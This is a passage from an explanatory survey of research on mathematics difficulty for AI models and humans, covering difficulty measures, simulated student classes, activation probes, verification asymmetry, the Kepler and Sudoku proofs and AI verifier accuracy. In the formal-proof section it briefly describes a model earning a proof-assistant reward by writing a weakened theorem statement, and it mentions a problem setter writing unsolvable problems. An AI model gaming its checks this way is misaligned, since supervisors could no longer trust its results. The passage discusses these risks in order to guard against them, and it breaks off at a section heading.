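The same paper offers one reason why models and people might find different questions hard. A model's failure rate seems to depend partly on wording that has nothing to do with the mathematics. Li, Xu and colleagues collected questions that they had reworded without changing the mathematics. One is about a table tennis tournament, and the new version mainly introduces the letters R and L for the numbers of right-handed and left-handed players. The answer is still 36, but Qwen2.5-72B solved only the original. Across such pairs, accuracy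 fell from 80% to 69% on easy questions and from 62.5% to 44% on hard ones. The researchers assume, without testing it, that people would find both versions equally hard. They also did the rewording with a model trained to make questions harder for other models, so ordinary changes of phrasing probably matter less.

### Solution length, certainty and the Putnam

*How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) tested whether other features of a model's attempt at a problem match expert difficulty ratings better than the model's success does. It used 1,000 problems from Omni-MATH and 1,000 from HARP, a collection of problems from American school competitions. Both datasets rate difficulty on the AoPS scale. Six models attempted the problems, and the researchers recorded the length and log probabilities of each solution.

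A model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the log probability is the logarithm of that number. The lowest log probability in a solution belongs to the token that had the lowest probability when the model wrote it, which may be a sign of uncertainty.

Helzerman and colleagues used Pearson correlations, which compare the values themselves instead of their ranks. The better measures correlated with the expert levels at about 0.35 to 0.40. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in level each measure explains:

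| Measure | HARP | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Lowest log probability | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Length of the problem | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Whether the model was right | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| Length of the model's solution | 17.5% | 6.4% |
| All of these, plus whether the problem includes code for a diagram | 30.2% | 18.4% |

On Omni-MATH, the length of the question explains about twice as much of the variation as whether the model answers it correctly does. All the measures together still leave about 70% of the variation unexplained on HARP and more than 80% on Omni-MATH.

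The levels may not mean the same thing in the two datasets. Helzerman and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to predict a problem's level from its text and a human solution. It got 42% to 57% of the levels exactly right on test problems from the dataset it was trained on. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, using the same six levels, it got 29% or 37% exactly right. Random guessing would get 17%.

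One comparison used 360 problems from the Putnam, an annual competition for undergraduates in North America. The AoPS scale puts these problems at levels 7, 8 and 9. Contestants' scores followed the levels closely, with a correlation of 0.80. The models' accuracy was about the same at all three levels, and their solution length and lowest log probability each correlated with level at below 0.10.

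A range of only three neighbouring levels makes a correlation harder to find, but the contestants' scores covered the same three. The 0.80 is probably slightly inflated, though, because the AoPS levels mostly follow question order and contestants tend to do worse on later questions. The marking also differed, since Putnam contestants earn points for written arguments, whereas a model called Omni-Judge checked whether the six models had reached the correct answer.

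A researcher who trained one of these six models on level 7 Putnam problems and tested it on level 9 problems would be moving to problems that are harder for students but not for the model. None of the six is a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering, so newer models may behave differently.

### Asking a model what students find hard

A model's mistakes might be a poor guide to how hard people find a question, even if the model could judge this when asked. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how difficult the questions were. The questions came from a medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. All of them had difficulty values from real test-takers.

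The average rank correlation with those difficulty values was 0.28, and no model averaged above 0.44 across the four exams. The 1,385 SAT mathematics questions had the highest average, 0.41, although their difficulty was labelled only "easy", "medium" or "hard".

Newer models did not judge difficulty better. On SAT mathematics, GPT-4o reached 0.55 and GPT-5 only 0.25. The advanced models' ratings clustered towards the easy end and seemed to overestimate how well students would do. When nearly every question is rated easy, the ratings give little information about which questions are harder.

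Li, Chen and colleagues also found that the models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results. This limits the gain from averaging over models, because averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share. Combining ratings from the best fourteen models raised the correlation on SAT mathematics to 0.66, from 0.56 for the best model alone, but adding weaker models lowered it. A researcher would also need the students' results to know which fourteen to use.

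The researchers then treated the 21 models as test-takers and estimated difficulty from their answers. On SAT mathematics, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.386 with the students' difficulty labels, slightly worse than the average rating. One problem was that the questions were too easy for the models. On more than half of the questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly, so the results hardly separated those questions by difficulty. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, 32% were solved by over 90% of the models.

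The ratings were not much better at predicting the models' own failures. In pairs of SAT mathematics questions where a model failed one and solved the other, the model had rated the failed question as harder about 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

### Simulating a class instead

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, came much closer to students' results by having models act as a whole class. They used 631 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests representative samples of American pupils and publishes the percentage who answer each question correctly. The method works as follows:

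1. The prompt tells the model to answer as a pupil in grade 4, 8 or 12 at one of four skill levels, using NAEP's descriptions of those levels.
2. The model does this for 300 imaginary pupils: 75 below basic, 105 basic, 75 proficient and 45 advanced.
3. A program marks the answers, and the share of correct ones becomes the predicted solve rate.
4. The researchers compare the predicted solve rates with the real ones.

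The Pearson correlations were 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12, and the rank correlations were almost the same. These figures come from an average of three of Google's Gemma models. The researchers seem to have chosen those three because they did best on these same questions, so the correlations are probably a little too high. Averaging all ten models in the study, which avoids this selection, still gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.74.

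When asked directly what percentage of pupils would get a question right, models failed to give useful estimates. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.14, and GPT-4o did no better than 0.15.

Simulation does so much better partly because the model doesn't have to judge how hard a question is. To give a good rating, a model has to estimate how pupils of different abilities will do and combine this into one number. In a simulation, it only has to answer the question repeatedly at different skill levels. If a question has an extra step or a tempting wrong option, more of the simulated pupils should get it wrong, which lowers the solve rate. The share of correct answers also gives a much finer scale than a single guess.

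Averaging over many answers helps too. When the class grew from 50 to 300 pupils, the correlation for the Gemma 2 9B model in grade 4 rose from 0.62 to 0.69. But averaging can't be the main reason, because Acquaye and colleagues also averaged ten direct estimates for each question, and those correlations stayed near zero.

The method only works if the model makes mistakes on roughly the same questions as pupils. Gemma 2 9B, which solves 72% of the questions when it answers as itself, simulated pupils fairly well, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.74. Llama 3.3 70B solves 92% and simulated them relatively poorly. Acquaye and colleagues conclude that weaker solvers often make better simulators, but there are exceptions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model solves 81% and reached a correlation of only about 0.43, while Qwen3 4B solves 93% and reached about 0.60.

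Strong models also imitate weak students poorly. When Li, Chen and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer SAT mathematics questions as a weak student, its accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.4%. Their prompt included little more than the student's low proficiency, whereas the NAEP descriptions list what pupils at each level can do. Such detail also helped in Zhou and colleagues' study of fraction problems. Acquaye and colleagues found that giving the imaginary pupils varied first names raised the grade 4 correlation for a class of 50 from 0.62 to 0.72, but they don't know why.

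Simulated classes predict how often real pupils fail much better than they predict which mistakes those pupils make. The simulated pupils' most popular wrong option matched the real pupils' on about 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. A four-option question has three wrong options, so picking one at random would match a third of the time. It is also unclear whether the simulation could rank olympiad problems, which most students fail and which are usually not multiple choice.

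### Reading difficulty from inside a model

The poor ratings might mean that models have no information about how hard problems are for people, or that they have it but don't express it well. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) looks for that information in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads a problem. It uses a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers choose weights that make the total match known difficulty scores as closely as possible, then test the probe on problems that weren't used to choose the weights.

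Lugoloobi and Russell took 500 problems from each of the two mathematics datasets in Easy2Hard-Bench: the competition problems, whose difficulty scores come mainly from human solve rates, and GSM8K, whose scores come from AI models' results. The researchers fitted each probe on 400 problems, tested it on the other 100, and repeated this until they had tested on every problem. They did this for 56 of the study's 60 models and tested the other four, which specialise in programming, only on coding problems.

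The best rank correlation was 0.88 for the competition problems and 0.58 for GSM8K. The lowest for the competition problems was 0.82, from a model with half a billion parameters that would presumably fail to solve most of them. A model can therefore hold information about how hard a problem is for people without being able to solve it.

This suggests that models contain more information about difficulty than their ratings show. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because each probe was trained on 400 problems with known difficulty scores, while Li, Chen and colleagues gave the models no examples when asking for ratings. They also tried probes at many layers and positions and reported the best for each model, which makes the probes' results look slightly better than they should.

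The gap between 0.88 and 0.58 is harder to interpret. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than model-derived difficulty, but the two kinds of score come from different sets of problems. The competition set runs from contests for young teenagers to a university-run tournament. A probe that only recognised the style of each contest would get much of the order right, especially since the AoPS ratings helped to place the contests on one scale. GSM8K contains only grade-school word problems, which differ less obviously from one another. Some of its difficulty scores are also very uncertain, and errors in the scores lower the correlation even for a perfect probe. Separating these explanations would require both kinds of score for the same problems.

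A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it solves a problem. To test this, Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in the direction the probe associated with easier problems. The model then solved more problems, and its solutions became shorter. When they shifted the activations toward harder problems, it generally did worse on medium and hard problems. So the direction affects what the model does, but the effect may have little to do with difficulty. In one example, the original model repeated a meaningless word until it reached its length limit, and the shift stopped this. Anything else that broke the repetition might also have helped.

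The researchers then trained this model by rewarding correct answers, and its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from about 65% to 76%. After training, probes for human difficulty worked as well as before or better, while probes for model-derived difficulty got worse, by up to half in some layers. The model-derived scores, which are for GSM8K problems, reflect what an earlier group of models got wrong, and those failures may become less informative about a model as it improves. This evidence comes from one training run of one small model, and the two kinds of difficulty were measured on different sets of problems. If the result holds more widely, difficulty scores from old models will go out of date faster than scores from human contestants.

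## What makes a solution hard to check

How hard a solution is to check depends on the problem, the particular solution, who reads it, and the tools and information the reader has.

A good school pupil could prove that among any five whole numbers there are three whose sum is divisible by 3. A short proof, which a reader can check in about a minute, uses the remainder (0, 1 or 2) that each number leaves on division by 3. If all three remainders occur, three numbers with different remainders have a sum divisible by 3, because 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Otherwise at most two remainders occur, so three of the five numbers must have the same remainder, and their sum is also divisible by 3.

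A pupil who misses that idea can list every pattern of five remainders instead. There are 3⁵ = 243 patterns, and for each one the pupil names three numbers that work. Checking the list at 15 seconds per pattern takes about an hour.

Now compare RSA-260. Multiplying its two 130-digit factors by hand takes 16,900 single-digit multiplications, and then all the additions.

| Problem | Solution | Aid | Rough effort to check |
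|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers | short proof | none | a minute |
| Five numbers | 243 patterns | none | an hour |
| RSA-260 | two factors | none | a day or more |
| RSA-260 | two factors | computer | a moment |

RSA-260 is easier to check than either proof for a reader with a computer, but much harder than both for a reader without one. Giving each problem a single number would rank the two problems in the same order for both readers, so the ranking would be wrong for one of them.

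A supervisor has to judge the solution that the model actually wrote, which may be the one with 243 patterns. As a single number for how hard a problem's solutions are to check, an average over typical solutions is therefore more useful than the difficulty of checking the easiest one. The average will change with the model that writes the solutions, the checkers and their aids, but it is acceptable if reported with those details.

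Some incorrect solutions to a problem are also harder to catch than others. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" A true negative rate measured on careless mistakes may therefore be much higher than the rate for mistakes that look right.

### Time, errors and disagreement

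Time is the easiest measure of checking difficulty to record, but it means little without an error rate, because any checker can go faster by reading less. If a proof has one wrong step, a referee who checks a random half of the steps has only a 50% chance of catching it.

True positive and true negative rates describe a checker's errors, but researchers can calculate them only if they already know which solutions are correct. Otherwise, they can still measure how often checkers disagree, since each disagreement means at least one checker is wrong. If two checkers each misjudge 10% of solutions, independently of each other, they will disagree on 2 × 10% × 90% = 18% of the solutions. But if both overlook the same kind of gap, they may never disagree and still be wrong 10% of the time, so agreement is less conclusive than disagreement.

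Label noise depends on the whole labelling procedure. If three independent checkers with 10% error rates label each solution by majority vote, about 2.8% of the labels will be wrong. Voting takes three times the work and doesn't make any solution easier to check.

A check can also do well on one of these measures and badly on another. It may be accurate but laborious, easy but unreliable, or so dependent on judgment that experts never agree on a verdict. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into "easy-to-verify" and "hard-to-verify" with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens.

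### The argument that checking is easier

The best-known argument that checking is easier than solving comes from computer science. It concerns families of yes-or-no questions that can be of any size. One such family asks whether a partly filled Sudoku grid can be completed. The usual puzzle has a 9 × 9 grid, in which every row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Larger versions use 16 × 16 or 25 × 25 grids.

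A family of yes-or-no questions belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that lets a program confirm the answer quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The certificate must be fairly short, because the program has to read it in that time. If the answer is "no", the program must reject anything offered as a certificate.

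For Sudoku, the certificate is the completed grid. A program compares it with the clues, then reads every cell three times, once each for its row, column and box. This takes 243 reads for a 9 × 9 grid and 768 for a 16 × 16 one. Finding the completed grid seems to be much harder, because the number of ways to fill the blanks grows very rapidly with the size of the grid.

The class P contains the questions that a program can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. Davidson and colleagues write that for many problems generating a solution is "provably" harder than checking one, and they relate this to P and NP. For problems in NP, that claim would require a proof that P and NP differ.

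In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei put the asymmetry more informally, saying that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. He proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. By "verifiable" he means that people agree on what counts as a good solution, and that checks are fast and accurate, can run in parallel, and can rank solutions by quality. A long proof can be slow to check even when people agree on what would make it correct.

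Wei allows for exceptions to the asymmetry. He thinks checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

### Where the argument stops

NP classifies families of problems by how their worst cases behave as the problems grow, so it doesn't measure how hard one particular problem is. A computer solves an ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku in a moment, even though Sudoku on grids of any size is among the hardest problems in NP. "Quickly" is also a loose standard, since a check that takes time proportional to the tenth power of the problem's size still qualifies. And the definition assumes that the checker is a program that never makes mistakes, while human referees can get tired and skip lines.

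The definition also requires a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". If a Sudoku grid has no completion, there may be no short proof of that. Many mathematical claims are of this kind, such as that no whole number has a certain property, that no arrangement is better than a given one, or that an equation has no other solutions.

A proof written out in full logical detail is a kind of certificate, because a program can check it step by step. But the proof may be enormous compared with the statement. In any consistent logical system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no program can take the length of a theorem and calculate a limit on the length of its shortest proof. With such a limit, a computer could decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide this.

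Sometimes producing a solution is easier than judging one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares this to darts: a bigger board is easier to hit, but its exact edge may still be hard to trace. For example, it is easy to draw two networks of points and lines that differ in structure by giving one an extra line. It can be much harder to tell whether two arbitrary networks have the same structure once the points have been relabelled. No known method is fast for every pair, but nobody has shown that the task is as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

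A supervisor can avoid some of this difficulty by accepting only solutions that are easy to check, such as two networks with different numbers of lines. This lowers the true positive rate, because the supervisor will also reject correct solutions that are hard to follow.

### Hard to solve, easy to check

An antiderivative of a function f is a function F whose derivative is f. Differentiation follows fixed rules, while finding an antiderivative often takes a good guess. One of the problems in Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, is to find an antiderivative of

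(sin(ln |x|) − cos(ln |x|)) / x².

For positive x, one antiderivative of (sin(ln x) − cos(ln x))/x² is −sin(ln x)/x. It is hard to see where this comes from, but anyone who knows the quotient and chain rules can check it by differentiating. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) makes the same point about differential equations, where substituting a solution into the equation justifies it even if nobody can justify the technique that produced it.

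Lai and colleagues use this asymmetry to have one AI model write hard problems for another:

1. The "setter" model writes a function and a claimed antiderivative.
2. SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, differentiates the antiderivative and compares the result with the function.
3. If they match, the "solver" model attempts the problem several times, and the setter's reward is the share of attempts that fail. If they don't match, the reward is zero.

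Without the check in step 2, the setter could earn the full reward by writing faulty problems that no solver could get right. Over three rounds of training, the solver's success rate on competition-level integrals rose from 28.8% to 51.0%. R-Zero, a method without this check, reached only 30.5%, although the two methods also differ in other ways. For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues have no check equivalent to differentiation, so they use a language model to judge the problems, which they say is less accurate.

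Even the SymPy check may reject some correct answers. The derivative may equal the original function but look quite different, and mathematicians have proved that no program can recognise every such equality once the expressions can combine enough kinds of functions.

The type of answer also affects how hard a solution is to check. If the answer is a formula for an antiderivative, the reader can check it by differentiating. But e^(−x²) has no antiderivative that can be written with the standard functions of a calculus course. To check a solver's claim that no such formula exists, the reader needs a proof, which takes much more mathematics than differentiation.

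### Hard to solve, hard to check

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the proof as consisting of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code.

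The argument assumes that a denser packing exists and concerns the balls around a single ball in it. A program lists every pattern these neighbours could form (over 5,000 in the original list), and other calculations rule the patterns out one by one. If the list leaves out a possible pattern, or a calculation wrongly rules one out, the proof fails.

Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that a panel of twelve referees reviewed the proof for years until they became exhausted and quit. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission. The *Annals of Mathematics* issued a policy at the time under which referees examine how authors guard against errors in computer code but need not check the code line by line.

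*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes an account of the review by the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias. Every specific assertion that the referees checked in detail turned out to be essentially correct, and they were strongly convinced that the approach worked. They could not certify the whole proof, but it was published anyway. Hales and several colleagues later corrected an error in one of its central estimates. The referees had not found this error, although checking many individual claims had given them good reason for confidence.

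### Easy to solve, hard to check

The proof with 243 patterns shows how a solution to an easy problem can be hard to check. If the pupil writes one pattern twice and leaves another out, the list still has 243 lines, and every line is correct. A reader who checks the lines one at a time will find no mistake. To find the missing pattern, the reader has to compare the list with the full set of patterns.

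The short proof doesn't help with this, because it shows only that the theorem is true. The supervisor should still reject the pupil's argument, but knowing that the theorem is true may tempt them to read the argument less carefully.

A computer could sort the 243 patterns and find the gap immediately, but only if its program specifies what a complete list should contain. In the work on Kepler's conjecture, Hales and colleagues found a bug in the program that listed the patterns. It had caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two patterns, though it had not affected the original proof. The final list has 18,762 patterns, so a reader would have been unlikely to notice by eye that two were missing.

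### Easy to solve, easy to check

For a very simple problem, checking and solving may be the same activity. If five boxes hold 50 marbles each and there are 20 more, a supervisor can work out the total of 270 about as fast as they can read someone else's solution. On a test made up of such problems and proofs like the 1998 one, solving and checking difficulty would seem to always rise together, because the test leaves out the antiderivatives and the long lists of cases.

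### "The minimum is 17"

In many mathematics problems, the goal is to find the smallest or largest number with some property. Checking an answer means checking that the number has the property and that no better number does, and one of these checks can be far harder than the other.

A proper Sudoku puzzle has exactly one completion. *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (McGuire, Tugemann and Civario, 2012) established that 17 is the fewest clues such a puzzle can have. Collectors have found 49,151 proper puzzles with 17 clues, and a reader can confirm that 17 is possible by giving any one of them to a Sudoku-solving program. The program finds a completion and then searches for a second. On a 9 × 9 grid, it takes only a moment to show that there isn't one.

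It is also easy to prove that seven clues are too few. They leave at least two digits out of the puzzle, and swapping two missing digits everywhere in a completed grid gives another valid completion. Nobody has found a comparable argument even for eight clues.

McGuire and colleagues searched every possible completed Sudoku grid for a 16-clue puzzle with only one solution. There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed grids, but many are versions of one another, for example with the digits renamed or the grid rotated. That leaves about 5.5 billion that are essentially different. Each contains about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ sets of 16 cells, far too many to test one by one.

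The researchers reduced the number by using unavoidable sets. Suppose the four corners of a rectangle in a completed grid hold 1 and 2 in one row and 2 and 1 in the other, and the rectangle spans exactly two boxes. Swapping the 1s and 2s gives another valid grid, so a puzzle with no clue in any of these four cells has at least two completions. The four cells are therefore an unavoidable set, and a proper puzzle needs a clue in every such set. This meant the program had to consider only sets of 16 cells that included a cell from every unavoidable set it had found. It ran a Sudoku solver on each of these, and none had a unique completion. The search ran for most of 2011 and took about 7.1 million core-hours.

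A reader could have tested a 16-clue Sudoku puzzle without trusting the program, but the program found none, so the result depends on it not having missed one. McGuire and colleagues stepped through the code line by line. They also adapted it to look for 17-clue puzzles and ran it on every grid known to contain one, and it found all the known puzzles. These tests make a serious bug less likely, but to check the result directly, a reader would have to repeat the search or run an equivalent one.

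An argument needing far less computation had already made a 16-clue puzzle look unlikely. Adding any one of the 65 remaining digits to such a puzzle would give a 17-clue puzzle with the same completed grid, so that grid would contain at least 65 of them. No one had found more than 29 in a single grid. This is good evidence, but it relies on the collection of known puzzles being nearly complete. An argument can also look like a proof and fail. In 2008 a 17-year-old entered one for the 16-clue result in a German science competition and later published it in a journal. The mathematician Sascha Kurz then found a gap that may be impossible to repair.

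*The minimal hitting set generation problem* (2016), which discusses algorithms for such searches, describes the result of McGuire and colleagues as proved conclusively. That judgment is reasonable, but most people who accept the result will rely on the researchers' method and tests, since few have the 7.1 million core-hours needed to repeat the search.

### What a reference answer changes

A supervisor with an answer key can mark "17" correct without any search. Chandak and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps AI graders. They had language models grade a small model's answers to level 5 problems from MATH, and compared the verdicts with those of a rule-based program. They report agreement as Scott's π, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

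DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answers and 0.98 with them. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answers, far better than DeepSeek V3 did without them. If half the answers being checked were correct, a score of 0.72 would mean the same verdict on 86% of all the answers, and 0.98 would mean the same verdict on 99%.

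The large gap makes sense, because a grader may have to solve the problem unless it is given the answer, in which case it only has to recognise that ½ and 0.5 are the same number. But the program that supplied the "true" verdicts also compared final answers, so the experiment did not test whether the reasoning was sound.

Comparing a solution with a reference answer can also be harder than checking it directly when a problem has many correct answers. For example, sin²x and −cos²x are both antiderivatives of 2 sin x cos x, because they differ by a constant. A grader who expects one and compares the formulas too literally will reject the other, but differentiating either one shows that it is correct.

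Wei describes an answer key as a way to make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. If an expert spends an hour producing a reference answer and the supervisor uses it to mark 1,000 solutions, the expert's work adds only 3.6 seconds per solution. The supervisor can't get this advantage for a problem that nobody has solved, because no reference answer exists.

### What a proof assistant changes

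A formal proof is written so that software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check it. In 2003 Hales, frustrated with the refereeing of his earlier proof of Kepler's conjecture, announced a project to produce a formal one, and a large international team finished it in 2014. The formal proof is about half a million lines of code, and Hales estimates that the project took 20 years of work in total.

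Most of it uses a proof assistant called HOL Light. The core of the program is a few hundred lines long and allows only ten basic rules of inference. HOL Light can't get tired, and it doesn't matter to the core whether a step is ingenious or tedious. The cost of the check depends mainly on the number of basic steps, including those needed for calculations:

| Material | Checker | Effort |
|---|---|---|
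| Original proof | twelve referees | years, without complete certification |
| Main part of the formal proof | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| A recorded list of the steps in that part | HOL Light's core, with a simple importer | about 40 minutes |
| The inequalities | HOL Light on Microsoft's cloud | about 5,000 processor-hours |
| The inequalities again | HOL Light at Radboud University | about 9,370 processor-hours |

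The list of recorded steps is faster to check because the original files also require HOL Light to search for some of the steps. So the format of a proof can change how long it takes to check, even when the logic is essentially the same.

This success didn't settle whether the 1998 proof was correct. The team checked a different solution to the same problem, because they had rewritten the argument to make it easier to formalise and corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. Hales and colleagues therefore say they can't claim to have verified the original text or its code. The project also moved much of the effort from the checkers to the people writing the proof, who did two decades' worth of work to make a five-hour check possible.

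As with the Riemann hypothesis, people still have to make sure that the formal statement is the right one. The team represents each ball of radius 1 by its centre, and defines a packing as a set of points at least 2 apart. The formal theorem says that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

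of the centres. As r grows, the second term becomes negligible compared with the first, which leaves Kepler's density of π/√18, or about 74%.

Suppose somebody had typed 3 instead of 2 for the minimum distance between centres in the definition of a packing. Balls of radius 1.5 around the centres would then not overlap, and would all fit inside a sphere of radius r + 1.5. By volume, there could be at most ((r + 1.5)/1.5)³ centres, which is about 0.30r³ when r is large. The formula allows about 0.74r³, so the theorem would follow in a few lines. HOL Light would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would not be Kepler's conjecture.

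Hales and his team kept the statement short so that people could read it, and proved some simple facts to show that its definitions behave as expected. They used another proof assistant, Isabelle, to prove that the list of patterns was complete, and translated that result into HOL Light by hand, a step Hales calls the weakest link in the project.

Mark Adams, a member of the team, advises anyone auditing a formal proof to assume malicious intent rather than rely on innocent errors being unlikely. His advice also applies to a model that is rewarded whenever a proof assistant accepts its work. If the model may also write the formal statement, it can earn the reward with the version that says 3. The supervisor can prevent this by setting the statement in advance, but then has to get it right.

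## How well AI verifiers check solutions to easy and hard problems

AI verifiers usually score worse on problems that are harder to solve. But these problems also tend to have longer solutions and fewer correct attempts, and experimenters often give them to stronger models to solve. Any of these can lower a verifier's score, so difficulty itself may not be the cause.

### Early results by dataset

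*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families. The problems come from four datasets that run roughly from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to hard olympiad questions (Omni-MATH). Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none, and a verifier has to do the same.

The score combines the share of correct solutions that the verifier passes with the share of faulty solutions in which it correctly identifies the wrong step. If these rates are a and b, the score is 2ab/(a + b), which later papers call balanced F1. This score is closer to the lower rate than an ordinary average is. For example, a verifier with rates of 90% and 30% scores 45, while the ordinary average is 60. A verifier that passes every solution scores 0 because it identifies no errors.

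*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists scores for several verifiers of that period:

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |

All five verifiers did much worse on the harder problems in Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, but even in 2024 the size of the drop depended heavily on the verifier. Llama 3.3 lost 40 points, while o1-mini, a reasoning model, lost 11.

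Part of the drop may come from length. Faulty solutions averaged 5.3 steps in GSM8K and 8.6 in Omni-MATH, so the first mistake could be in more places in Omni-MATH. Length can't explain all of the drop, though. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), even some weaker models could check the family with the second-longest proofs.

The labels also became less certain as the problems got harder, even though the annotators had doctoral-level training and could see reference solutions. Among the faulty solutions kept in the dataset, the first three annotators all agreed on 67% in GSM8K and 48% in Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, mainly because no three of up to five annotators agreed, so the scores leave out many of the solutions that experts found hardest to judge.

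### Accepting correct solutions

A combined score doesn't show whether a verifier is rejecting correct solutions or accepting incorrect ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured these two errors separately. They used 2,347 mathematics problems from eight benchmarks and 15 models, each of which served as both solver and verifier. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o.

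The experiment had four stages:

1. Each model attempted every problem 64 times.
2. The researchers averaged the 15 models' pass rates on each problem and used the average to sort the problems into four equal groups, from hardest to easiest.
3. They picked eight of each model's attempts at each problem, four correct and four incorrect where possible.
4. Each verifier read the problem and an attempt, without a reference answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

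These verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of correct solutions (the true positive rate) as the problems got easier. The share of incorrect solutions they rejected (the true negative rate) showed no clear trend with difficulty.

The researchers' explanation is that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. A verifier that did only this would accept 30% of correct solutions to a hard problem that it solves 30% of the time. It would accept an incorrect solution only if it reached the same wrong answer. If one in twenty of its wrong answers matched the solver's, it would accept 3.5% of incorrect solutions. On an easy problem that it solves 95% of the time, it would accept 95% of correct solutions and 0.25% of incorrect ones. The true positive rate is therefore much lower on the hard problem, while the true negative rate is above 96% on both.

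To test the explanation, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's reasoning on thousands of correct solutions. In the hard group, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own attempt at the problem in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. This supports the explanation but does not explain most of the rejections.

When Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before giving a verdict, however, their true negative rates also improved as the problems got easier. The finding that difficulty doesn't affect the detection of mistakes may therefore hold only for models that answer fairly quickly. Today's leading models mostly reason at length, so the Qwen3 results may apply to them better than the main finding does.

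The difficulty ranking came from the same 15 models that verified the solutions. True positive rates followed a similar trend when the researchers estimated difficulty from how much one small model's answers varied, but that estimate still measures difficulty for models. People and models often disagree about which problems are hard, so the trend would probably be weaker if problems were ranked by human solve rates.

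### Some rejections may be justified

In this experiment, a solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer, but the verifier is told to identify any mistakes. A verifier that rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad argument therefore follows its instructions but is marked wrong.

This matters more for hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions whose final answers were right and found the following shares with at least one wrong step:

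| Dataset | Right answer, faulty reasoning | Highest true positive rate for a perfect checker of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 81.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 48.2% |

If solutions were graded only by their final answers, a verifier that judged the reasoning perfectly would appear to get much worse as problems got harder. Zhou and colleagues used problems from three of these datasets and solvers from the same two model families, among others, so this effect probably influenced their results, though it is unclear how much. Some wrongful rejections were real errors, because GPT-4o had itself solved the problem incorrectly.

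This objection applies less to the true negative rates, because if the reference answer is right, a solution with a different final answer must contain a mistake.

### Who wrote the solution

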